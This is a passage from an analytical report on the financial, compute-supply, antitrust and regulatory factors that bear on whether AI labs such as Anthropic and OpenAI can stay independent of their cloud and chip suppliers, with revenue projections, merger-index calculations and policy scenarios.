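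This works only while the chip company has equipment to spare. If another customer would pay $10 billion in cash for the same equipment, supplying it to the lab on credit costs the chip company $10 billion in lost sales. Supplier finance should therefore be most generous when chips are plentiful. Chips are scarce in 2026, so Google and Broadcom probably have other reasons to help Anthropic, such as winning customers from Nvidia. Google also owns part of Anthropic.

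A lab gets computing power before it has the revenue to pay for it, without giving up any votes, but the help is tied to one supplier's equipment. Anthropic can't lease Nvidia chips using Broadcom's promise. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease on the machines Anthropic needs to recover, so Broadcom's leverage would be greatest if Anthropic got into financial trouble.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It pointed to the nearly $50 billion that investors had lent Anthropic's partners for a programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But The Information, introducing a panel of neocloud executives, called capital the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI's evidence comes from one lab whose sales were growing rapidly. OpenAI's trouble raising $20 billion suggests that lenders and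 investors watch growth closely, so finance could become the limit for some labs but not others.

### When compute outgrows revenue

A short formula shows how long a lab can keep increasing its compute. Let s₀ be the share of revenue that the lab spends on compute today, g the multiple by which its compute spending grows each year, and r the multiple for revenue. After t years, the share is:

s₀ × (g ÷ r)ᵗ

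If a lab spends 60% of its revenue on compute, and that spending grows 2.5-fold each year while revenue doubles, compute spending will exceed revenue after about 2.3 years. If the growth rates are reversed, compute spending falls to 36% of revenue over the same period. The table adds three cases that use recent figures.

| Case | Now | g | r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
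| Compute outgrows revenue | 60% | 2.5 | 2 | 75% | 94% | 117% |
| Revenue outgrows compute | 60% | 2 | 2.5 | 48% | 38% | 31% |
| Anthropic, if revenue keeps its third-quarter pace | 58% | 4 | 4.6 | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Anthropic, if revenue triples each year | 58% | 4 | 3 | 77% | 103% | 137% |
| OpenAI, if revenue doubles each year | 100% | 3 | 2 | 150% | 225% | 338% |

Anthropic's prospects are very different in the third and fourth rows, although either growth rate would be excellent for a lab. A small error in forecasting revenue can therefore cause a large error in forecasting whether Anthropic will need rescuing.

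A lab also runs short of money well before compute takes all its revenue, since it has staff and marketplace fees to pay. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and kept an adjusted margin of 15%, so other costs took about 27%. It would therefore break even with compute at about 73% of revenue. In the first row of the table, a lab with Anthropic's other costs would pass that point in under a year.

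Anthropic would then have to cover the difference from its cash. Suppose its annualised revenue of $68 billion doubles each year, its annualised compute bill of about $40 billion grows 2.5-fold, and other costs stay at 27% of revenue.

| Year | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $136 billion | $99 billion | $37 billion | About zero |
| 2 | $272 billion | $248 billion | $73 billion | −$49 billion |
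| 3 | $544 billion | $619 billion | $147 billion | −$222 billion |

The shortfalls add up to about $270 billion, so $264 billion would last almost three years. If the growth rates were reversed, Anthropic would have a surplus of about $45 billion in the first year and would never need the money.

The third year is hard to believe, though, because Anthropic's compute bill would be close to the hyperscalers' total capital spending on AI in 2026. Anthropic would also have spent $966 billion on compute in three years, although its commitments through 2030 come to only $447.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic hasn't yet committed to most of the spending in this example, so it could slow down before running out of cash.

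Slowing down would be harder for OpenAI. To cut compute spending from 100% to 60% of revenue in two years while revenue doubled each year, it could increase that spending at most 1.55-fold a year, about half the recent rate. Its rivals might keep growing faster.

### If scaling slows

The limited supply of chips is a reason to expect every lab's compute growth to slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, the two labs' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

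Continuing to quadruple would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the article, this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Training runs also can't keep getting longer. They have been lengthening by about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than nine months probably aren't worthwhile. Developers could use more chips at once instead, but that would need more capital.

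A general slowdown would help the stand-alone labs. If their compute spending grew no faster than the hyperscalers' spending does now, about 1.7-fold a year, a lab whose revenue doubled would spend 51% of it on compute after one year, down from 60%. But a shortage also raises chip prices. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, so a lab's bill may grow faster than the computing power it gets. A slowdown would also do little for a lab that had to stop while Google carried on.

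### If revenue stops growing

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026), which offers two explanations. AI coding agents may have become good enough for widespread use in late 2025, causing a burst of growth that will fade, as happened after ChatGPT's launch. Or each improvement in the models may open up new kinds of work, in which case growth could last much longer.

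OpenAI's two flat months are limited evidence for the first explanation, because customers disliked its newest model and may have gone elsewhere. Price cuts are a second warning, since lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a fall in demand would reach it quickly. Suppose its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030:

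1. It would take in about $289 billion over those four and a quarter years.
2. Other costs at 27% would use $78 billion, leaving $211 billion for compute.
3. Commitments of $447.5 billion would leave a shortfall of about $236 billion.
4. The $264 billion of cash and credit would cover it, with about $28 billion to spare.

This is a surprisingly good result for a company with no growth, and it means that a plateau alone would not force Anthropic to sell itself this decade. But the margin is thin. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion over time for compute that has no fixed price yet, which could easily use up the spare $28 billion. Some of the commitments are conditional or allow Anthropic to leave, though.

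OpenAI has no comparable cushion. It had raised about $11 billion of its current round by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网, enough to last about three months at the rate it expects to burn cash this year.

### A second share sale

Anthropic raised more in its listing than any company before it, so there is no precedent for raising that much twice. Investors were eager to buy shares in 2026, when they also bought $85 billion of new Alphabet stock. A lab is most likely to need a second sale in a bad year, when less money will probably be available.

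Anthropic would have to give up much more of the company if it sold shares after a crash. The listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, which is about 18 billion shares at the offer price of $83, presumably including some that it has promised but not yet issued. To raise another $117 billion at that price, it would need to issue about 1.4 billion new shares, and the buyers would own about 7% of the company. If the price had fallen by two-thirds, it would need to issue 4.2 billion, and the buyers would own about 19%. Neither sale would take away the founders' majority of the general vote, so dilution alone wouldn't end Anthropic's independence, but investors in a weak market might refuse to buy on those terms.

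Suppliers may not be able to fill the gap, because bad news about one lab can reduce the value of the companies that lend to all of them. *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% and the Nasdaq index fell 2.4% on 4 December, after news of OpenAI's stalled growth. Broadcom and other chipmakers also fell. OpenAI was only part of the cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had also faced hostile questions in the Senate.

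In a downturn, the public investors who bought most of Anthropic's new shares would probably withdraw first. A lab that still needed money would then negotiate mainly with its suppliers, like the biotech firms that, when they couldn't sell shares, gave their large partners more control.

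## Whether a lab can switch its supplier of computing power

A supplier can demand tough terms from a struggling lab only if the lab cannot buy computing power elsewhere. To switch, the lab needs another company with suitable chips to spare, and software that runs well on those chips.

### Who owns the chips

Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's share is its own TPUs. The other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

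The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Neoclouds, SpaceXAI, Chinese companies and many smaller buyers owned the other 29%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can't match a significant minority of the world's chips to a named company. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute.

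The owners of computing power also rent from one another. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Google rents from SpaceX. A lab that tries to rent from a neocloud may therefore be bidding against the hyperscalers it wants to leave.

Akimitsu's score of 1,410 for cloud computing is a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. It is below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Chip ownership looks similarly concentrated. If Google has 25% of the chips and the other four hyperscalers share 46%, those five companies contribute at least 1,150 points to the index.

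Akimitsu also warns that a score can mislead when it covers too broad a market. A company that needs a few servers can choose among dozens of clouds, but few of them can offer a lab several hundred megawatts in one place. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI data centres belong to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. Of these, only Oracle doesn't develop its own frontier models.

Akimitsu thinks the main danger of a bottleneck is losing access to the input, because most scarce inputs are too small a part of the final cost for their price to matter much. This is true of the gallium in a chip, but a lab like Anthropic spends more than half its revenue on compute, so a higher price could hurt it almost as much as a shortage.

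### What moving to another chip involves

A lab can move work between two clouds that both rent out Nvidia chips without changing much of its code. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium takes several kinds of work:

1. **Software.** Engineers write most of a model's code in a general framework, such as PyTorch or JAX. For the busiest parts they often write special routines in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. TPUs and Trainium can't run CUDA, so engineers have to rewrite those routines.
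2. **Networking.** A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's newer racks let every chip reach every other chip through switches, while Google wires each TPU directly to a few neighbours. A division that works well on one design can leave chips waiting for data on the other.
3. **Tuning.** Chips differ in how much memory they have and how fast they can read it. Engineers adjust the code until the new chips spend most of their time calculating.
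4. **Checking.** Different chips round numbers slightly differently. The lab has to confirm that a model still trains properly and gives equally good answers.

Poorly tuned code can cancel out the savings from a cheaper chip. Suppose a new chip costs 30% less than an Nvidia chip for the same computing power on paper, but the lab's code runs on it at only 60% of the speed it should. The lab then pays 70 ÷ 60, or about 17% more than it would with Nvidia chips, for the same work.

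A lab can usually switch suppliers more easily for running a finished model than for training one, because running it uses fewer chips at once and a fault affects some answers instead of ruining weeks of work.

Anthropic is the best documented case of a lab using several kinds of chip. It runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia chips and AMD chips, and has built software that assigns each job to one of them. That software took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus passage that Forlini quotes. Once a lab has such software, moving a job between types of chip should be much quicker. OpenAI is less flexible because it predominantly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI, although it can rent those from many companies.

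A lab whose software runs on any supplier's chips can still switch only if another supplier has chips available. Anthropic describes itself as working in a "compute-constrained environment" and buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If a supplier left on 90 days' notice and Anthropic had not already ordered replacement capacity, it could be short of compute for nine to 15 months.

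The long wait also raises the amount a lab has to order. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continues, a lab that wants to match the largest data centre 14 months from now has to order about four times the computing power of today's largest.

### Running sites and announced sites

A press release announcing gigawatts of capacity can refer to data centers that are finished, under construction or only planned. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) separates current from projected capacity, using satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

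| Site | Supplier and user | Running in 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX, for Anthropic | More than 300 MW | Rental until 2029, unless either side gives notice |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack, for Anthropic | 42 MW in August | 378 MW in early 2027 |
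| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf, for Anthropic | None | 401 MW by early 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, for OpenAI | None | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Georgia | OpenAI | None | 3,200 MW |
| SB Energy campus | SoftBank's SB Energy, for OpenAI | None | 10,000 MW |

The table also draws on Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, Cape Fear Advisors, PitchBook, Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026), and Collins's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (2026). Some of the announced figures may include power for cooling, which Epoch AI leaves out.

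The four running sites total about 2.2 gigawatts. OpenAI's two largest announcements alone total 13.2 gigawatts, about two-thirds of the combined capacity (20.4 gigawatts) of the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. OpenAI's announced $30 billion budget for Georgia can't cover the whole 3.2-gigawatt project, which would cost more than $120 billion to build and equip at about $38 billion a gigawatt. The budget probably leaves out most of the chips.

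Power supply is a common reason for delay. Vantage, a data centre developer, is building a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The first gas plant permit for the site allowed 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. In November 2026 Texas replaced it with a permit for 2,582 megawatts, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). The state's governor-elect has promised to pause permits for data centres.

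### Renting from someone else

The most developed way for a lab to reduce its dependence on one supplier is to use several large clouds at once, as Anthropic does with its April 2026 deals for Trainium chips and TPUs. Broadcom is due to supply the TPUs between 2027 and 2031, according to InterCapital. The two deals let Anthropic buy additional computing power from whichever supplier offers better terms, but its minimum payments to the three big clouds make it hard to cut back with any of them.

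OpenAI's main alternative to Microsoft is Oracle, which has no frontier model of its own to favour. Abilene shows that Oracle can deliver computing power on a large scale. Its weakness is that its capital spending already exceeds the cash it earns from operations.

Neoclouds are more numerous than hyperscalers but smaller. Forkast describes a six-year, $10 billion deal between Anthropic and Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of Nvidia chips in Norway. That capacity is about an eighth of what Amazon already runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, so Anthropic would need many such deals to replace a hyperscaler.

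A rival lab can sometimes supply computing power faster because it has already built the data centres. SpaceXAI was adding 660,000 AI chips in 2026, for a total of nearly 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). But a rival may also want its chips back. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in spare capacity, software changes and slower service. PitchBook assumed a rent of $1.25 billion a month. The full rent is now about two and a half times that, so the cost of leaving has probably risen.

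### A lab's own chips and buildings

A lab that leases chips directly doesn't have to go through a cloud company to use them. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack leases the buildings and a financing company owns the TPUs that Anthropic uses. Google can't take those TPUs back for its own models, though Anthropic still depends on Google's chip design.

OpenAI has gone further by designing a chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. It took nine months to get from the start of design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. In early tests it did substantially more work per watt than the best existing chips, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI designed it for inference, so it will still need Nvidia chips for training. The first machines are due by the end of 2026 in data centres run by partners such as Microsoft. Jalapeño can therefore make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but not much less dependent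 on the cloud companies.

Anthropic also mostly leases its data centres rather than owning them. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its first dedicated data centre opened in 2026, after the company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US*, 2025). Anthropic secures the building and power early and chooses most of the chips later, so it can put one company's chips in a building it first planned for another's.

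Anthropic has made long commitments in exchange for this freedom. Its chip leases from Broadcom last five years, but some of its power and data centre contracts last 20 years, with no cap on the fuel costs it must cover. It could change chip suppliers three times during one power contract, but it would still owe the power payments if it needed less computing. The landlords and power companies don't have their own models, so they have no reason to hold Anthropic back.

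### When a cloud gains from shutting a lab out

A cloud company that sells its own models might gain from foreclosure, which here means giving a rival lab less capacity, older chips or later delivery. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) formally models a similar problem one step further down the chain. In the paper's setup, a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells an application that competes with those other companies build on its model. The provider can give those companies' requests slower or less reliable service than its own application gets.

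Besanson finds that giving rivals worse service pays if:

α × m × s₁ × (1 − s₁ + s₂) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the provider gains, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the provider's profit on each sale of its own application, and s₁ and s₂ are the market shares of that application and of each rival. The right side is the access revenue the provider loses, where p is the price rivals pay for access, ρ is the chance that a rival uses the provider at all, η is the percentage fall in that chance when service gets 1% worse, and q is the quality of service rivals receive.

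With α at 0.5, m at 2, s₁ at 0.5 and s₂ at 0.1, the left side is 0.3. With p at 0.6 and both ρ and q at 0.8, the right side is 0.6 × η. Giving rivals worse service is therefore profitable for the provider only if η is below 0.5. If rivals can leave more easily than that, the provider does better by serving them well.

The same trade-off applies to a cloud company and a lab. Anthropic's ability to run on four kinds of chip raises η for each of its suppliers. Besanson also models a provider that gives its strongest model only to chosen partners, and a cloud company could similarly keep its newest chips for itself while honouring every contract for older ones. But Besanson's model has only one provider. It also omits that cloud companies own shares in the labs and can rent the same chips to someone else in a shortage, both of which matter a lot for compute.

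Suppose a cloud declines to renew a block of chips that would earn it $50 million a year in profit from a lab. Without the chips, the lab turns away customers who would have brought it $200 million in profit. The cloud loses $20 million in marketplace fees on those customers and $30 million through its 15% stake in the lab. The cloud's own model would earn as much from each customer as the lab's does, after paying the usual rent for chips.

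| Situation | Rent lost if no customers switch | Fees lost | Lost through shares | Share of customers the cloud must win to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chips would otherwise stand idle | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | 40% |
| The same, but the lab replaces half of them elsewhere | $50 million | $10 million | $15 million | 60% |
| Another customer wants the chips | None | $20 million | $30 million | 25% |
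| The same, but the cloud owns no shares in the lab | None | $20 million | None | 10% |

In the first row, the cloud earns $80 million by winning 40% of the customers. Serving them also keeps 40% of the chips busy, which recovers $20 million of the rent. The total gain of $100 million exactly covers the losses.

During a chip shortage, a cloud can refuse to supply a lab without losing rent, and the lab has more trouble finding chips elsewhere. Both effects are present to some degree in 2026. Existing contracts limit what a cloud can do, so the greatest risk to the labs is being refused capacity they have not yet booked, especially the newest chips.

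To gain much from squeezing a lab, a cloud also needs a model good enough to win the lab's customers. Epoch AI thinks Google's internal lab is much more advanced than Amazon's or Microsoft's. If Amazon squeezed Anthropic, many of Anthropic's customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google, and Amazon would gain little beyond its stake in OpenAI. Google could plausibly win a quarter of them with Gemini. In Besanson's rough comparison of four companies, Google and OpenAI also have the strongest incentives to foreclose, though the comparison concerns access to models rather than computing power.

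Google has so far kept agreeing to supply Anthropic with more TPUs and is one of its largest suppliers, despite any such incentive. The incentive would be stronger if Google sold its Anthropic shares while chips were still scarce.

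## What governments may forbid, permit or force

A cloud company that would profit from pressuring or buying a lab still has to consider how governments would respond. Merger law can stop a takeover, while lax enforcement or rules that only a large company can afford to follow can make one easier. A government might also take some control of a lab, which would keep the hyperscalers from controlling it but would not leave it independent.

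### How a court would judge a takeover

The main American merger law, section 7 of the Clayton Act, bans purchases whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The Justice Department or the FTC would have to persuade a judge that harm was reasonably likely, but not that it was certain.

If Google tried to buy Anthropic, the government's simplest argument against the deal would be that both companies sell models. Under their 2023 guidelines, the American antitrust agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. Akimitsu puts the index for usage of frontier models at about 1,150. Suppose Google has 15% of that market and Anthropic has 20% (invented shares). The merger would add 600 points and raise the index to about 1,750,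 which is below 1,800, but the agencies would still presume it illegal because the merged company would have 35% of the market.

1. Separately, the two companies contribute 15² + 20² = 625 points.
2. Together they would contribute 35² = 1,225 points, so the merger adds 600.
3. The index rises to 1,750, just short of 1,800.
4. The merged company's share is 35%, so the agencies would presume the merger illegal anyway.

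If the buyer were Amazon, whose Nova models have perhaps 2% of the market, the merger would add only 80 points and the presumption would not apply. Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, and the outcome would depend heavily on how the judge defined the market. Anthropic would probably have a much larger share of a market limited to coding models sold to businesses.

The government would therefore rely mostly on foreclosure in a case against Amazon or Microsoft, which means showing that the merged company could deny rivals something they need and would profit by doing so. If Amazon bought Anthropic, for example, it might keep Claude off Google's and Microsoft's clouds, or give Anthropic chips that OpenAI had hoped to rent. The CMA had a similar worry that Microsoft could limit other cloud and software companies' access to OpenAI's models.

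Foreclosure cases are harder to win. In 2023 a federal judge refused to stop Microsoft from buying Activision, a games publisher, partly because Microsoft had promised to keep *Call of Duty* on a rival's console. Amazon could make a similar promise about Claude. The FTC had more success against Nvidia's bid for Arm. But nearly every chip designer needed Arm, whereas a cloud that lost Claude could still sell GPT.

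A buyer could also argue that the lab would otherwise fail. American courts accept this defence only if the target can't recover through bankruptcy and no other buyer would do less harm to competition. The second condition is a problem for the absorption view, in which the supplier is the natural rescuer. If OpenAI collapsed and Oracle, which has no frontier model of its own, made a reasonable offer, Microsoft would struggle to show that no other buyer would do less harm.

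### What American officials have done about the partnerships

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the fullest official account of the ties between labs and clouds. It draws on internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic up to September 2024. It found that the deals left open the possibility of a full acquisition of the labs, which some of the companies had recognised in their own documents and others were less receptive to.

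The staff also found less visible kinds of influence. At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of a lab's important decisions. Cloud companies could see the models' performance and the labs' finances and infrastructure needs, and some deals allowed each side to place engineers in the other's offices. The labs had to spend a large part of their investor's money on that investor's cloud. In the FTC's announcement of the study, Khan said the partnerships can "create lock-in".

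The study did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, voted to publish it but objected to its section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that three deals were too few to support conclusions about the industry. But he also wrote that the agency must ensure that big technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". President Trump made him chairman three days later. Given that warning, his dissent is a poor reason to expect the agency to approve a takeover.

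The study also gives little reason to expect action against the existing stakes. The law firm Troutman, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considered its significance under the new administration uncertain. The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI concerns harm to consumers. According to *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe* (Curi, 2026), the agency sent both labs subpoenas about safety incidents, marketing and privacy, then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in October.

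Google came closest to being forced to sell its stake in Anthropic during an antitrust case about search. After a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its AI investments. Anthropic objected that this would hurt its ability to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments. The judge's decision that September let Google keep the stake, so Google was free to buy more Anthropic shares at the listing.

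### Why Britain let three partnerships stand

The CMA can review a deal only if it is a "relevant merger situation". One company must gain at least material influence over the other, and the target must be large enough in Britain, measured by its turnover or by the two companies' combined share of supply. All three partnerships failed this preliminary test, for different reasons.

| Partnership | Influence | Size in Britain |
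|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Material influence since 2019, but no later step up to control | Not decided |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Not decided | Too small on both measures |
| Google and Anthropic | No material influence | Turnover too small, share of supply not decided |

The CMA never decided whether the partnerships harm competition. Its head of mergers said the Microsoft decision was not "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the government's push for growth had "defanged" the CMA, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. Political pressure may have influenced the Microsoft decision, but it explains the Amazon decision less well, because that one came in 2024 and depended on a sales figure.

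The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* found that Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, which was then the turnover threshold for review. The threshold has since risen to £100 million, but Anthropic's annualised revenue is now about $68 billion, so it would exceed the threshold even if only 0.2% of its sales were British. A new deal that gave Amazon material influence would therefore almost certainly be open to review. The same decision describes Amazon's right to hear first of any possible change of control at Anthropic, with time to make a counteroffer. If that right survived Anthropic's listing, any other bid for the company could prompt one from Amazon.

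Google supplies Anthropic with computing and resells Claude under non-exclusive deals, but a side letter it first signed in October 2022 gives it a right to be consulted on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the regulator learned of the letter's terms only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. An outsider relying on public documents could easily miss similar terms.

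### New rules for cloud companies

European regulators have been more active on cloud computing than on the partnerships. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as the first cloud gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large digital services. The companies have six months to comply with duties that include letting customers move their data and switch between software services, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*.

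Neither cloud met the law's numerical thresholds. The Commission relied instead on its view that both are important gateways between businesses and customers, which it had set out in June in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). Amazon will challenge the decision in court. Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growing power, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026). Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the omission matters for the labs because Google probably has the strongest incentive of the three to shut out a rival lab.

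Britain has moved more slowly. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board declined to make this a priority, after both companies reduced their charges for moving data out and made their services work better with others. In October the CMA said the companies could do more and that it might still open a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). It also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The proposal covers how Microsoft treats rivals to its Copilot assistant, and the CMA must decide on it by 13 February 2027.

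These measures would mainly help the labs on the revenue test. A company that buys Claude through Amazon could move to another cloud more easily, so Amazon would have less hold over Anthropic's customers. The measures would do little about compute, because no rule in either jurisdiction makes a cloud company rent scarce chips to a lab on the terms it gives its own researchers.

### Pushing labs into larger companies

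A government can also make absorption more likely by leaving some deals alone. American companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a large purchase of voting shares. They don't have to do so when they buy non-voting shares, and they generally don't have to when they hire a lab's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its models. The agencies can still investigate afterwards, but by then the researchers have moved and a court can't order them back.

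Britain has shown that merger law can apply to such deals. The CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger because the core team had moved to Microsoft, which also had access to Inflection's technology. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had little business in Britain, according to *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* by the law firm Linklaters. That reason would not apply to a similar deal with Anthropic or OpenAI.

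Safety rules can favour large companies too, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every lab. If audits, testing and legal work cost $500 million a year, that would be about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but more than twice Cohere's 2025 revenue of $240 million. Such rules would push small labs towards a sale but have little effect on the two labs this forecast covers.

Antitrust law similarly gives labs a reason to merge, as a side effect. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ways that rival labs could cooperate on safety, such as testing each other's models, pooling computing power or agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A pact to pause could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output, and subscribers have already sued four AI companies over an alleged slowdown pact.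 Two teams inside one company can agree to pause without that risk. Felstead proposes legal safe harbours for the labs, modelled on existing protections for joint research. The effect on mergers is probably small, since the legal right to agree on a pause would not justify a trillion-dollar acquisition.

### What Washington could decide instead of the labs

In September 2026 the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. The audits will let outsiders see more of what happens inside the labs, but each lab still decides what to train.

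Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. They differ in how much they would leave to the labs. The percentages below are rough estimates of the chance that each becomes law, in recognisable form, before the next Congress ends in January 2029.

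| Measure | Who would decide on training and release | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The lab, with outside auditors | Already in effect, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | The lab, with no binding federal safety standards, unless the regulator blocks a model | 20% |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | The lab decides on training, and the regulator must approve the release of advanced models | 10% |
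| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | The lab, with government evaluators inside it and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | 5% |

Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government a direct say over the pace of training. The MONITOR Act would affect it indirectly, since a lab is unlikely to spend billions on a model it expects the regulator to reject.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January, which makes all three ideas more likely. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill the old Congress doesn't pass. Under current Senate rules most bills need 60 votes, so Republicans could still block them, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. Of the three, the FRONTIER Act has the best chance because it would require the least of the companies. A weaker law that wrote the accord's audits into statute is more likely than any of them.

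These measures would make control of a lab worth somewhat less to a buyer, because the buyer could no longer decide alone when to release a model. They would not change who owns a lab or elects its board.

### Emergency powers and public ownership

The president already has some power to direct companies without owning them. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must renew periodically, lets the government allocate scarce materials and require companies to fill its orders before other customers'. In a crisis, a president might use it to claim computing power for military work or to press a lab to accept terms it had refused. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made the second use less remote.

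Seizing a lab would be much harder. President Truman took over the steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so buying the company would cost more than the government spends on defence in a year.

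A government minority stake is more realistic. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised, and agreed not to take a board seat. A tenth of Anthropic would cost about $110 billion, compared with roughly $9 billion for the Intel shares. Intel also needed the money, whereas Anthropic has plenty. OpenAI is the more likely candidate, because a government that feared its collapse could offer a rescue in exchange for shares instead of a sale to Microsoft or Amazon.

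A lab under state control would pass the voting test as worded, because a government isn't a larger company, but it wouldn't be independent in the ordinary sense. Forecasters should count state control as a separate outcome from independence and absorption. A stake like the US government's in Intel wouldn't count as state control, because it doesn't let the government choose most of the directors.

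### Separating clouds from models

Some critics want to prevent the conflict of interest instead of policing it. Khan argued in a 2019 article that a company shouldn't both run a dominant platform and compete with the businesses that depend on it. This idea could be applied to AI in several ways.

- **Sell the labs.** A company that rents out computing on a large scale could not develop frontier models. Google would have to part with Google DeepMind, while Amazon and Microsoft would give up Nova and MAI.
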